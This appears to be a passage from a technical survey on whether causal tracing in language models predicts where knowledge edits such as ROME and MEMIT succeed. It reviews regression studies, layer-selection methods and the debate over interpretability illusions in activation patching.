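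The ROME paraphrase row is the most informative because the layer leaves 72% of the variance unexplained. Tracing accounted for about a thirtieth of that. So the ceiling explains why the layer looks so dominant, but the main finding, that the trace of a fact barely predicts how well an edit will work, doesn't depend on it.

Even the small gain for paraphrases may not be evidence for tracing, because $R^2$ is the same whether a relationship is positive or negative. A 3% share of the variance corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.18 in size within a layer. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

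The fine-tuning results also help to explain the agreement in the 2022 study. The tracing effect alone explained 6.2% of the variance in fine-tuning's rewrite score, but adding it to a regression that already included the layer increased the explained variance by only 0.2 percentage points. Tracing effects and fine-tuning scores both tend to be higher in overlapping sets of layers. Tracing can therefore help someone who hasn't yet tried editing the model, but only by indicating which layers generally work better, which a few trial edits would also reveal.

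The true link could be somewhat stronger than the measured one. One reason is measurement error, which shrinks the correlation between two quantities. If half of the variation in each were noise, a true correlation of 0.36 would be measured as 0.18. Even then, tracing would explain only about 13% of the variation in edit success that isn't noise.

The regression compares different facts edited at the same layer, while someone using a trace wants to compare different layers for the same fact. Some facts are probably harder to change at any layer, perhaps because the model is more certain of them. The regression has no term for this and counts it as unexplained variation. Adding each fact's average score as another predictor would bring the regression closer to comparing layers for the same fact.

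### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Tracing starts from a noised subject and restores the true answer, while an ordinary edit starts from a clean prompt and installs a false one. Hase and colleagues designed four more editing tasks to narrow this gap, which they illustrated with the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the ordinary edit) | Clean | Make "Sweden" more likely |
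| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Make the model's answer to the noised prompt more likely |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noised subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

A locating method should be well suited to Fact Erasure, since knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with deleting it. This test used only the 489 facts to which the model gave a probability of at least 2%, so that there was something to erase. Fact Forcing tries to make the model give an answer such as "Spain" when the subject is unreadable. This has little practical value, but the task has the same input and aim as tracing.

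They tried each task with four methods: ROME, fine-tuning one layer, fine-tuning five adjacent layers, and MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-like change over several layers (five here). The five-layer methods can change exactly the layers that the trace restored. The table shows how much of the variance in the rewrite score the regressions explain for two of the methods.

| Task | ROME, layer alone | ROME, with tracing | Fine-tuning five layers, layer alone | Fine-tuning five layers, with tracing |
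|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Across all 20 pairings of task and method, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and adding the tracing results never raised that by more than 3.2 percentage points. For erasure, they added almost nothing. Editing five layers instead of one made no real difference, so a mismatch between the number of layers restored and the number edited isn't the cause of tracing's small contribution.

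Only fine-tuning on Fact Forcing showed a visible positive link. Tracing added 2.7 points of explained variance when the edit changed one layer and 3.2 when it changed five, or about 9% of the variance that the choice of layer left unexplained. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noise in the prompt, because changing the target answer or switching between raising and lowering a probability made little difference in the other tasks. Their reasoning is reasonable but incomplete, because ROME and MEMIT received the same noised prompts and tracing added only 0.3 and 0.9 points for them. The link seems to depend on both the noise and an editing method that is free to change a layer in any direction.

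All four Fact Forcing results, including the gain of 0.3 points, were statistically significant (p < 0.0001) on an F-test, which checks whether an extra predictor explains more than chance would. With thousands of combinations, almost any real link passes such a test, however weak. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

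### Checks with other data and another locating method

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with one thing changed at a time. The most useful checks are those that could have rescued tracing.

- **Facts with concentrated effects.** If a fact is spread over many layers, every edit hits some part of it. For the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, the layer explained 92.7% of ROME's rewrite score, tracing alone 2.0%, and both together 92.9%.
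- **Another dataset.** ZSRE consists of ordinary questions instead of sentences to complete. The layer explained 79.5% of the variance in the rewrite score and tracing 4.2%.
- **Another model.** In GPT-2 XL they edited 14 of the 48 layers and tried only Error Injection and Fact Forcing. Tracing added at most about two points, again for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning.
- **The original scores.** With the unscaled measures of the 2022 study, the correlation for ROME at layer 6 was −0.006.

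They also tried ablation in place of tracing. They set the MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero in five adjacent layers of a normal run and measured what share of the right answer's probability disappeared. The correlation with edit success was again near zero at each layer. This extends the finding to a second locating method, though zeroing is a crude form of ablation and a more refined version might predict edit success better.

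An edit can also damage the model's general knowledge of the subject. For example, after an edit to an island's location, the model may start to treat the island as a university campus. To estimate this damage, the researchers had the unedited model write short texts beginning "[subject] is a" and checked how probable those texts were under the edited model. On this test, late layers were generally better places to edit than early ones, roughly the reverse of the other scores. Including this measure made the differences between layers smaller and moved the best layers slightly towards the middle.

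These results come from short English prompts given to two older models with at most 6 billion weights. Later studies have revisited the question with newer models.

### One layer for every fact

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, asked how much editing would improve if the layer were chosen separately for each fact. They edited each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. This gave them the best layer for each fact and what they call the golden layer, the single layer with the best average over all facts. They scored edits by rewrite accuracy, the fraction of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly.

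The table compares these two with the layers chosen using tracing and a gradient method on a small separate sample of facts. It covers ZSRE, which consists of questions, and WikiBio, which consists of biographies and where the new answer is a long statement.

| Dataset and model | Layer picked by tracing | Layer picked by gradients | Best single layer | Best layer for each fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
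| ZSRE, GPT-2 XL | 0.967 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| ZSRE, Llama 2 | 0.959 | 0.963 | 0.967 | 0.969 |
| ZSRE, Gemma 3 | 0.858 | 0.954 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| WikiBio, GPT-2 XL | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.826 | 0.890 |
| WikiBio, Llama 2 | 0.882 | 0.956 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| WikiBio, Gemma 3 | 0.682 | 0.812 | 0.854 | 0.930 |

On most datasets, editing the same layer for every fact scores almost as well as choosing the best layer for each one. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, since the last column gives the highest of dozens of scores for each fact, picked after the results were known. Datta and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant in five of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. But a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the two are equal, and scores near 1.000 leave little difference to detect, so the size of the gaps is better evidence than the number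 that were significant.

On WikiBio, where edits are hard enough to leave room for improvement, the best single layer beat tracing's choice by 0.14 in GPT-2 XL and 0.17 in Gemma 3. Another experiment in the same study suggests that the GPT-2 XL gap may have a different explanation, though it looks like strong evidence that tracing points to the wrong place. The experiment tested how layers chosen on one dataset perform on another, which gives WikiBio scores for five layers.

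| Layer edited in GPT-2 XL (counting from 0) | Rewrite accuracy on WikiBio |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.748 |
| 15 | 0.781 |
| 16 | 0.802 |
| 17 | 0.819 |
| 19 | 0.826 |

The five best layers lie in the region that causal tracing identified in 2022. The layer chosen from the new trace scored 0.689, so it was not among them. Datta and colleagues chose layers for WikiBio from about 30 facts, which is few for locating a peak, and long statements may be harder to trace than one-word answers. In GPT-2 XL, the 2022 average would therefore have been a better guide to editing these biographies than the new trace on a small sample.

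Tracing was still somewhat useful for choosing a layer. On ZSRE, Datta and colleagues also compared the layer chosen by tracing with the average of three random layers. Tracing's layer had a higher overall score, which combines several measures of an edit, in all three models (0.694 against 0.635 in GPT-2 XL, for example). On reworded questions in Gemma 3, however, it did worse than the random layers (0.704 against 0.769). This fits the earlier regressions, where tracing carried some information about layers on average and almost none about individual facts.

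The researchers describe golden layers as depending on the model and little on the data. That holds better for GPT-2 XL than for Llama 2 or Gemma 3. Across the five datasets, the best single layer ranged from 15 to 19 in GPT-2 XL, from 4 to 19 in Llama 2, and from 13 to 35 in Gemma 3. This variation hardly matters on easy datasets, because many layers score almost the same. It does matter on WikiBio, where a layer chosen on CounterFact scored 0.681 in Gemma 3, compared with 0.852 for a layer chosen on other WikiBio facts.

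The best layer also depends on what counts as a good edit. In GPT-2 XL, editing the last layer best preserved unrelated answers on every dataset, presumably because an edit there changes almost nothing. On WikiBio, layer 19 was best for installing the new statement, but layer 37 had the best overall score.

### Choosing a layer from gradients

Trying every layer is expensive, so Datta and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs no edits. For each sample fact they compute two gradients on the unedited model, one for the old answer and one for the new. A gradient here is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the rate at which the model's error on an answer changes as each weight changes. For each layer $L$ they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, then sum over the sample:

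$$\phi_L = \sum_i g_{L,i} \cdot g'_{L,i}$$

where $g$ is the gradient for the old answer, $g'$ the gradient for the new one, and $i$ runs over the facts. They pick the layer with the highest total, after dropping layers whose totals are outliers. A layer scores highly if its weights strongly affect both answers and do so in similar directions.

To a first approximation, the smallest weight change that lowers the error on the new answer by $\delta$ has length $\delta / \lVert g' \rVert$, where $\lVert g' \rVert$ is the length of the new answer's gradient. The inner product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so for a single fact the change has length at most $\delta G / \phi_L$, where $G$ is the length of the largest old-answer gradient in any layer. They conclude that a high score $\phi_L$ guarantees that a small change is enough, and that small changes should have fewer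 side effects.

The guarantee is correct, but it is an odd reason to use this score, because $g'$ alone already gives the exact size of the smallest change. An invented example with two layers of two weights each and $\delta = 1$ shows the difference.

| Layer | Old-answer gradient | New-answer gradient | Score $\phi$ | Guaranteed limit | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 8 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
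| B | (0.5, 0) | (4, 1) | 2 | 1.58 | 0.24 |

Choosing by score gives layer A, though layer B needs the smaller change. It is also not obvious that a positive score marks a good place to replace the old answer with the new one, because it means that a small step towards the new answer makes the old answer more likely too. The score may be positive because the two answers share something, such as both being cities.

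The case for the method is therefore mainly empirical. When Datta and colleagues ranked layers on WikiBio by the new answer's gradient alone, they got the same layer as the full method in Llama 2 and Gemma 3. Adding the old answer's gradient helped only in GPT-2 XL, where it raised rewrite accuracy from 0.406 to 0.748. The full method usually beat tracing, though on WikiBio it fell short of the best single layer in every model. It was also 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, while tracing sometimes took about as long as trying them all. When tracing takes as long as the edits it is supposed to save, it would be worth using to choose a layer only if it chose a better one, and on these results it doesn't.

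### Masked diffusion models

Park and Jo expected tracing to be an unreliable guide to where edits work, so they selected layers by testing edits directly. They moved a window of four MLP layers through two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, one layer at a time. At each position they edited facts at the last subject token with an adapted MEMIT and recorded how often the model then produced the new answer. They compared the resulting curve with the tracing curve and with two other locating methods, a gradient-based attribution and a knockout that sets ten adjacent MLP layers to zero.

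The comparison uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two curves put the windows in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Curves compared | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and editing success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The locating methods agreed closely with one another in both LLaDA and Dream. The tracing peaks matched the layers where edits worked in LLaDA but not in Dream, so in Dream the agreement between locating methods was a poor guide to where edits work.

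Neither rank correlation is strong evidence on its own. Dream's tracing effect falls off after the early-to-middle layers, while edits keep working over a much broader range, with the best window succeeding on 97% of the facts. When many windows succeed at similar rates, differences of a percentage point decide their order, so a low rank correlation can come from trivial differences. A high one is also easy to get because neighbouring windows share three of their four layers, which makes both curves smooth, and two smooth curves that peak in similar places will correlate strongly.

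The 0.98 in LLaDA also does not conflict with the earlier results on GPT-J. Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so they could compare only layer averages. The regressions on GPT-J removed those averages to examine individual facts.

Their smaller test on three other diffusion models, using 100 facts and five windows of layers in each model, shows that layers with similar success rates on the edited prompts can differ on paraphrases. In LLaDA-1.5, edits to layers 2 to 5, 4 to 7 and 6 to 9 all succeeded on 95% of the edited prompts, but on 57%, 59% and 56% of the reworded ones. Success rates varied more in DiffuLLaMA, from 86% to 96% on the edited prompts and from 42% to 67% on the reworded ones.

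The token where tracing peaks can also differ from the token where edits work best. In DiffuGPT-m, a small model, tracing peaked at the first token of the subject. Edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token, which was the best position for edits in all three models.

### Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

In the same study, Park and Jo ran the layer sweep on two ordinary models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 500 CounterFact facts. They ranked windows of layers by combined success on the edited prompt and its paraphrases. The best window was layers 1 to 4 in Llama 3 and layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5. They left the score for preserving other facts out of the ranking because the windows that did best on it tended to be those where the edit barely worked.

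For Llama 3 this is close to the peak at layer 4, which Huang and colleagues found by tracing the same model and Kwon and colleagues found by tracing Llama 3.1. Someone who used those traces to choose where to edit would have picked a reasonable region. Again the agreement is between averages, and edits in the best windows succeeded on 494 of the 500 facts in Llama 3 and on all 500 in Qwen2.5, which left little or no room for improvement. These sweeps can rule out bad regions, but they can't show whether tracing an individual fact would have improved on a fixed window.

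### Models that also take images

In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view from the golden-layer study. They argue that editing the same layers for every fact mostly teaches a model to produce the target output without changing the underlying association, so the correction doesn't carry over to logically related questions. They would prefer to locate each fact separately, but an image adds so many tokens to the prompt that tracing every fact takes too much computation.

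Their substitute needs one run of the model. At the last token of the prompt, they convert the residual stream into word probabilities just before and just after each MLP layer, and score the layer by how much it raises the new answer:

$$c_\ell = \log P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - \log P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})$$

The method then edits the layers with the highest scores. It considers only the upper half of the network because earlier tracing work on such models found most of the effect in middle to late layers. Unlike causal tracing, the scoring uses the end of the prompt instead of the subject, never intervenes on an activation, and measures support for the new answer that the edit is meant to install, so a high score doesn't mean that the layer stores the old fact. The system also includes a trained network that generates the weight changes and a classifier that determines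 when to apply them, so its overall performance can't be credited to the choice of layers without a comparison that changes only the layers.

Their benchmark results for older methods are more directly useful here, because they show that methods with similar scores on an easy test can differ widely on a harder one. On the image-and-text model BLIP2-OPT, four methods each corrected between 95.8% and 100% of the edited questions: fine-tuning the language part, fine-tuning the vision part, only adding examples to the prompt, and editing visual representations. On a stricter test of whether the correction generalises, they scored 12.6%, 8.7%, 16.0% and 53.9% respectively. If some locations are better to edit than others, the difference should appear on a test like this, but not in the rewrite score that most comparisons of tracing and editing rely on.

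## What the mismatch between tracing and editing shows

Concluding from these comparisons that causal tracing doesn't find where a model stores its facts requires accepting several other claims. Researchers who accept the same measurements disagree about which claim to reject.

### The argument that tracing failed

For a single fact, the argument combines four claims:

1. The model stores the fact in one place.
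2. Tracing finds that place.
3. The best edit changes the weights in that place.
4. The best edit is somewhere other than where tracing points.

These claims can't all be true. If the model stores the fact in one place, tracing finds that place, and the best edit changes it, then the tracing peak and the best edit must be in the same place. People who say that tracing failed reject the claim that tracing finds the place, but there are grounds for doubting each of the other claims too.

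| Claim | Grounds for doubting it |
|---|---|
| The model stores the fact in one place | Restoring a single MLP layer at the subject recovers almost nothing, and several kinds of component each add part of the answer |
| Tracing finds that place | The peak moves when experimenters change the corruption, the score or the wording |
| The best edit changes that place | Hase and colleagues and Saynova and colleagues hold that tracing and editing answer different questions, and an edit may override a fact without changing its source |
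| The best edit is elsewhere | Most layers give almost equally good edits |

ROME worked almost equally well in nearly every layer of GPT-J, so most facts have no single best layer to edit that tracing could have missed. It is harder to explain why edits succeed in layers that tracing doesn't pick out.

The argument also moves from a causal claim about location to an editable one, since tracing points to activations and an edit changes weights.

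### Tracing and editing as different questions

Hase and colleagues reject the claim that the best place to edit a fact is the place that tracing identifies. In their view, tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, and editing shows where a change to the weights can best alter the answer. Saynova and colleagues agree, and add that tracing can locate a fact accurately even if it is a poor guide to editing.

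Tracing has still been useful for editing, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best on average.

Separating the two questions removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why edits work in so many layers. It also suggests that tracing and editing should agree better when the editing task resembles tracing. The link was still weak for Fact Forcing, the editing task closest to tracing. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that the mismatch has deeper causes.

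This view also removes some of the evidence for tracing. If a failed prediction about editing doesn't count against a trace, a successful edit can't count in its favour, and the 2022 study used ROME's success as evidence for its traces. Hase and colleagues draw the same conclusion about many studies that checked a location by intervening there.

### Overriding a fact from another layer

To explain why edits work in layers that tracing doesn't pick out, Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. They summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit could correct the model's output without changing the weights where the fact was originally stored.

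A hypothetical example shows how little the location of an edit might matter. Suppose ten middle layers each add 0.4 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", for a total lead of 4. If an edit makes some other layer contribute −8, "Rome" leads by 4. If the edit instead makes one of the ten layers contribute −8, that layer's original 0.4 is also lost, and "Rome" leads by 4.4. Both edits succeed. Editing a layer that helped supply the fact has a slightly larger effect, but the difference would hardly change a rewrite score already close to 1.

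Hase and colleagues point out a problem with their own suggestion. Randomly reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. So it should matter where a fact enters the residual stream, and it would be surprising if almost any layer could supply it.

The difficulty is less serious for ROME than for swapped layers. ROME optimizes the new output vector through all the layers above the edited one, so it tends to find a vector that those layers can use. Nothing adapts a swapped layer to its new neighbours. Fine-tuning a single layer has the same advantage as ROME, since it adjusts the weights according to the model's final output.

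Benz and colleagues give an example of what an override may look like inside the network. They used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. Before and after the edit, they converted the residual stream at each layer into a ranking of words.

| Version of the model | Layer | What the ranking shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", is eighth |
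| Original | 42 | "South" is first |
| Edited at layer 17 | 24 | "Germany" is first |

They argue that if an edit had updated the model's own knowledge, the new answer should emerge at a similar depth to the old one. The new answer, "Germany", appeared 15 layers before the first sign of the old one, South Africa, and 18 layers before "South" became the top prediction. This fits the idea that ROME inserts a strong signal for the new answer and leaves the usual recall process unchanged.

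The example doesn't show that the old fact is still stored elsewhere in the weights. ROME optimizes a vector to make the new answer very probable, and such a vector might push "Germany" to the top early even if the edit were in the right layer. The ranking is also only a rough guide to what the middle layers represent, and the example covers only one fact in one model.

Benz and colleagues report in a footnote that causal tracing pointed to layer 7 for this prompt, and that an edit there gave qualitatively similar results to the one at layer 17. If the new answer had behaved unnaturally only because the edit was in the wrong layer, moving it to the traced layer should have helped. Either the trace was wrong too, or ROME overrides the fact wherever it is applied.

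### If the tracing map is unreliable

The remaining possibility is that the traces themselves are unreliable. Benz and colleagues lean toward this explanation because the trace's peak moved when they reworded a fact, and Saynova and colleagues found that the trace pattern also depends on how the model arrives at its answer. If the trace for each fact is mostly noise, it won't predict editing success.

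Repeating the traces would show how much of the mismatch noise can explain. An experimenter would trace every fact twice, with fresh noise and a different wording the second time, and correlate the two sets of tracing effects at each layer. Call that correlation $R_T$, and let $R_E$ be the same figure for editing results from two separate runs. If the errors are independent, then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_T R_E}$$

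Suppose repeated traces correlate at $R_T = 0.6$ and repeated edits at $R_E = 0.9$. If tracing and editing were perfectly linked, their measured correlation would then be about 0.73. The strongest result for ROME in GPT-J, on paraphrases, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 within a layer. Noise could reduce a perfect link to 0.18 only if $R_T$ were about 0.04, with $R_E$ still at 0.9. The traces would then be almost pure noise, which is hard to believe when averaging over different groups of facts repeatedly gives similar regions. However, noise could still be hiding a moderate link between tracing and editing.

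Repeatable traces could also be consistently wrong. A trace might always peak where the model recognises the subject, whether or not it stores the fact there. Only tests with facts planted in a known layer can rule this out.

### Does a successful edit confirm a location?

Researchers often reason in the other direction. They find a candidate location, change something there, and treat the expected change in behaviour as confirmation that the location is right. Hase and colleagues point out that such an experiment doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether the chosen component has to change to get the result, or whether it is the best one to change.

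Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed an example in which the evidence from editing looks as strong as it could be, yet the location isn't special. They studied truthfulness rather than the recall of single facts, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They scored answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so that the model couldn't do well by refusing to answer.

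Wang and Veitch started from an earlier method that trains a small classifier on each attention head's output to separate true answers from false ones. The method picks the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and adds a fixed vector to their outputs as the model writes. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 randomly chosen sets of the same size. Editing the selected heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random sets often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this would confirm that the method had located the right heads.

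The comparison is flawed because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors it adds. If a head's activations don't separate true answers from false ones, its vector will be noisy, so the edit may fail even if a better vector at that head could have changed the behaviour. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained a rank-one change to the weights that combine the heads' outputs, restricted to the chosen heads, to raise the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones.

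With these better edits, editing the 16 located heads worked about as well as training all the heads together. Editing the random sets that had looked useless before now often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then sampled 24 single heads and found five, none with an accurate classifier, where editing that head alone matched training all the heads together.

If the 24 heads are a fair sample, about a fifth of the model's heads could do this, or between 95 and 415 of them allowing for sampling error. The other 19 heads did less well, so location matters to some extent. The located heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" even though they aren't special for controlling what it writes, but they caution that their results don't establish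 this either.

Truthfulness is a broad tendency that many parts of a network may influence, while the location of the Eiffel Tower is one association, so a random head may be able to shift truthfulness but not that association. But ROME edits show a similar pattern, succeeding at almost every layer. Both cases also show why the quality of the editing method matters. A weak method can make a location look special because it happens to suit that location, and a strong one can hide real differences between locations because it succeeds everywhere.

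### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a change can succeed in a layer that normally does nothing for the task. They studied a finer form of activation patching, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along one direction and leaves the rest alone. (A direction is a particular mix of the activation's entries.)

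Their explanation depends on the second matrix of an MLP layer, which shortens the hidden vector before the layer adds it to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden vector have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such directions causally disconnected. Other directions are dormant, meaning that changes along them would affect the output, but the hidden vector's value along them is nearly the same on every normal prompt.

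They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. The output equals $x$, and the signal reaches it through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ is disconnected from the output, and $h_2$ is dormant because it is 0 for every input. The table shows what happens when an experimenter runs the network on 1 and copies in values from a run on 5.

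| What the experimenter copies | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction mixing $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Along it, the run on 1 has the value $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the run on 5 has $5/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$. This difference comes entirely from $h_1$, which can't affect the output. The patch spreads it over both entries, giving $h_2$ a value it never has in normal use. The output changes exactly as if the experimenter had found the real signal in $h_3$.

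To see whether this happens with facts, Makelov and colleagues took pairs of prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, such as those about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair and layer, they searched for one direction in the MLP's hidden vector that would make the model swap its answer. They found directions that strongly changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Replacing the whole hidden vector also had a negligible effect. An experimenter who saw only the first result would have concluded that the layer held the fact.

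The same reasoning applies to model edits. ROME adds a matrix $ab^{\top}$ to a layer's second matrix $W$, where $b$ detects the subject and $a$ is the signal the layer sends out when the subject is detected. The edit therefore works only if the subject is recognisable in the activations and later layers respond to $a$. Both conditions can hold whether or not the layer helped with the fact before the edit.

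Makelov and colleagues make the link precise with an operation on the hidden vector $x$ that removes its component along a direction $v$ of any length. Its effect on the layer's output is

$$W\big(x - (v^{\top}x)\,v\big) = \big(W - (Wv)\,v^{\top}\big)\,x$$

The right-hand side is a rank-one edit of $W$. They searched for the $v$ that best imitated each ROME edit. The part of $v$ that $W$ ignores is free to vary, and in the $v$ they found, it mostly serves to detect the subject. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the imitation raised the new answer's probability and disturbed the layer's overall output by close to the same amounts as ROME. When the part of $v$ that $W$ ignores was removed, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

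They offer this to explain why ROME works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. It explains the widespread success well, but the close match begins just above layers 17 and 18, where people usually apply ROME to this model. They also tested the imitation only on the edited answer and the overall disturbance, not on other facts that the edit should have changed. Unlike a patch meant to explain the model, an edit can legitimately activate a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show that the fact was already stored there.

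### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that the directions reflect how the network represents information, and that a good method should find them. They had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used.

Their main technical objection is to the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. Applied to $h_3$ in the tiny network, the test leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction everybody agrees is real.

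The example is weaker than it looks, because the same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so both directions would fail. The outputs are also low because the calculation leaves the remaining direction at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original study's code rescales it to length one, and say that this makes the problem worse. But with rescaling, the example gives an output of exactly 5 for both directions. The network has only one output number, so everything that survives the removal points the same way, and the rescaled test can't tell real directions from misleading ones. The tiny network is therefore weak evidence of how the test performs in a real layer. The general warning still holds, because a real signal can also vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so a direction with a disconnected part isn't necessarily misleading.

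Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against some of the experiments. In the John and Mary task, a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small cut the correct name's lead by 46.7%, and by 13.5% without its disconnected part. But it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also show that a lead can fall by half while the probability of the right answer moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the lead is a lot for one component, because a few such components together would change the answer.

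The objection for facts is that each search used a single pair of prompts for both training and testing. A direction fitted to one pair may encode only "give the other prompt's answer" and probably wouldn't work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting directions to many examples and testing them on new ones. The objection weakens the claim that the patches reveal how GPT-2 XL handles facts, but it barely affects the point about editing, because ROME also fits its change to one fact at a time.

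The best evidence that these directions can mislead comes from a control experiment. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the MLP layer in the names task with random numbers, which can't store anything about the task, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where every signal passing along a token position has to appear. In the names task, a direction found there kept nearly all its effect when they removed the disconnected part.

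### Tests that could separate the explanations

If traces fail to predict the effects of edits only because tracing changes activations and editing changes weights, a trace should still predict the effects of other changes to activations. Suppose the trace for one wording shows that the activation at "Tower" in layer 15 carries the city. Replacing that activation with the one from the Colosseum prompt should then make the model answer "Rome" in other wordings too. If it doesn't, the difference between activations and weights can't explain the failure.

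If edits override facts, the layers that supplied the old answer should still support it after the edit. In the Musk example, "South" might still rise in the rankings around layer 40 of the edited model without reaching the top. This test can miss an override, because a strong early signal for "Germany" may change what the later layers do.

Rewording the question is a weaker test than it appears. Words after the subject can't change the activations at the subject's tokens, so an edit there acts the same way whatever follows. ROME's high success on paraphrases could therefore be expected even if the edit were only an override. A harder test refers to the subject by another name, such as "la dame de fer" for the Eiffel Tower. The edit may not take effect with the new name, and the model may give its old answer.

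The side effects of edits are also hard to interpret. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured how far editing one fact shifted the output of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 on other facts. They predicted the shift from how similar the two facts' activations were at the last subject token. The rank correlation between predicted and measured shift was 0.70 to 0.92 across five editing methods, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for a method that compares gradients. They sampled pairs of facts to cover a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise such correlations. An edit that responds to a particular pattern of activations will disturb facts with similar patterns whichever layer it is made in, so these results don't show whether the edited layer stored the fact.

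Questions about what an edit implies are more informative. If a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also say that the tower is in Italy and that the Tiber is the nearest large river. Baser and colleagues describe two benchmarks that test such implications. RippleEdits tests facts related to the edited one, and MQuAKE uses questions that chain several facts together. Makelov and colleagues cite the studies behind both as evidence that edits often fail to carry over to logically related facts.

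Such failures fit the override account but don't prove it. The model may have learned "The Eiffel Tower is in France" as a separate association, in which case even a perfect rewrite of the link to Paris would leave it unchanged. The test should use only implied questions that the original model answers using the fact being edited. Experimenters could then edit the traced layer and several others, match the edits for rewrite score, and compare how often the implied answers change. If they change more often after edits at the traced layer, tracing gives information that rewrite scores don't about how the model stores the fact.
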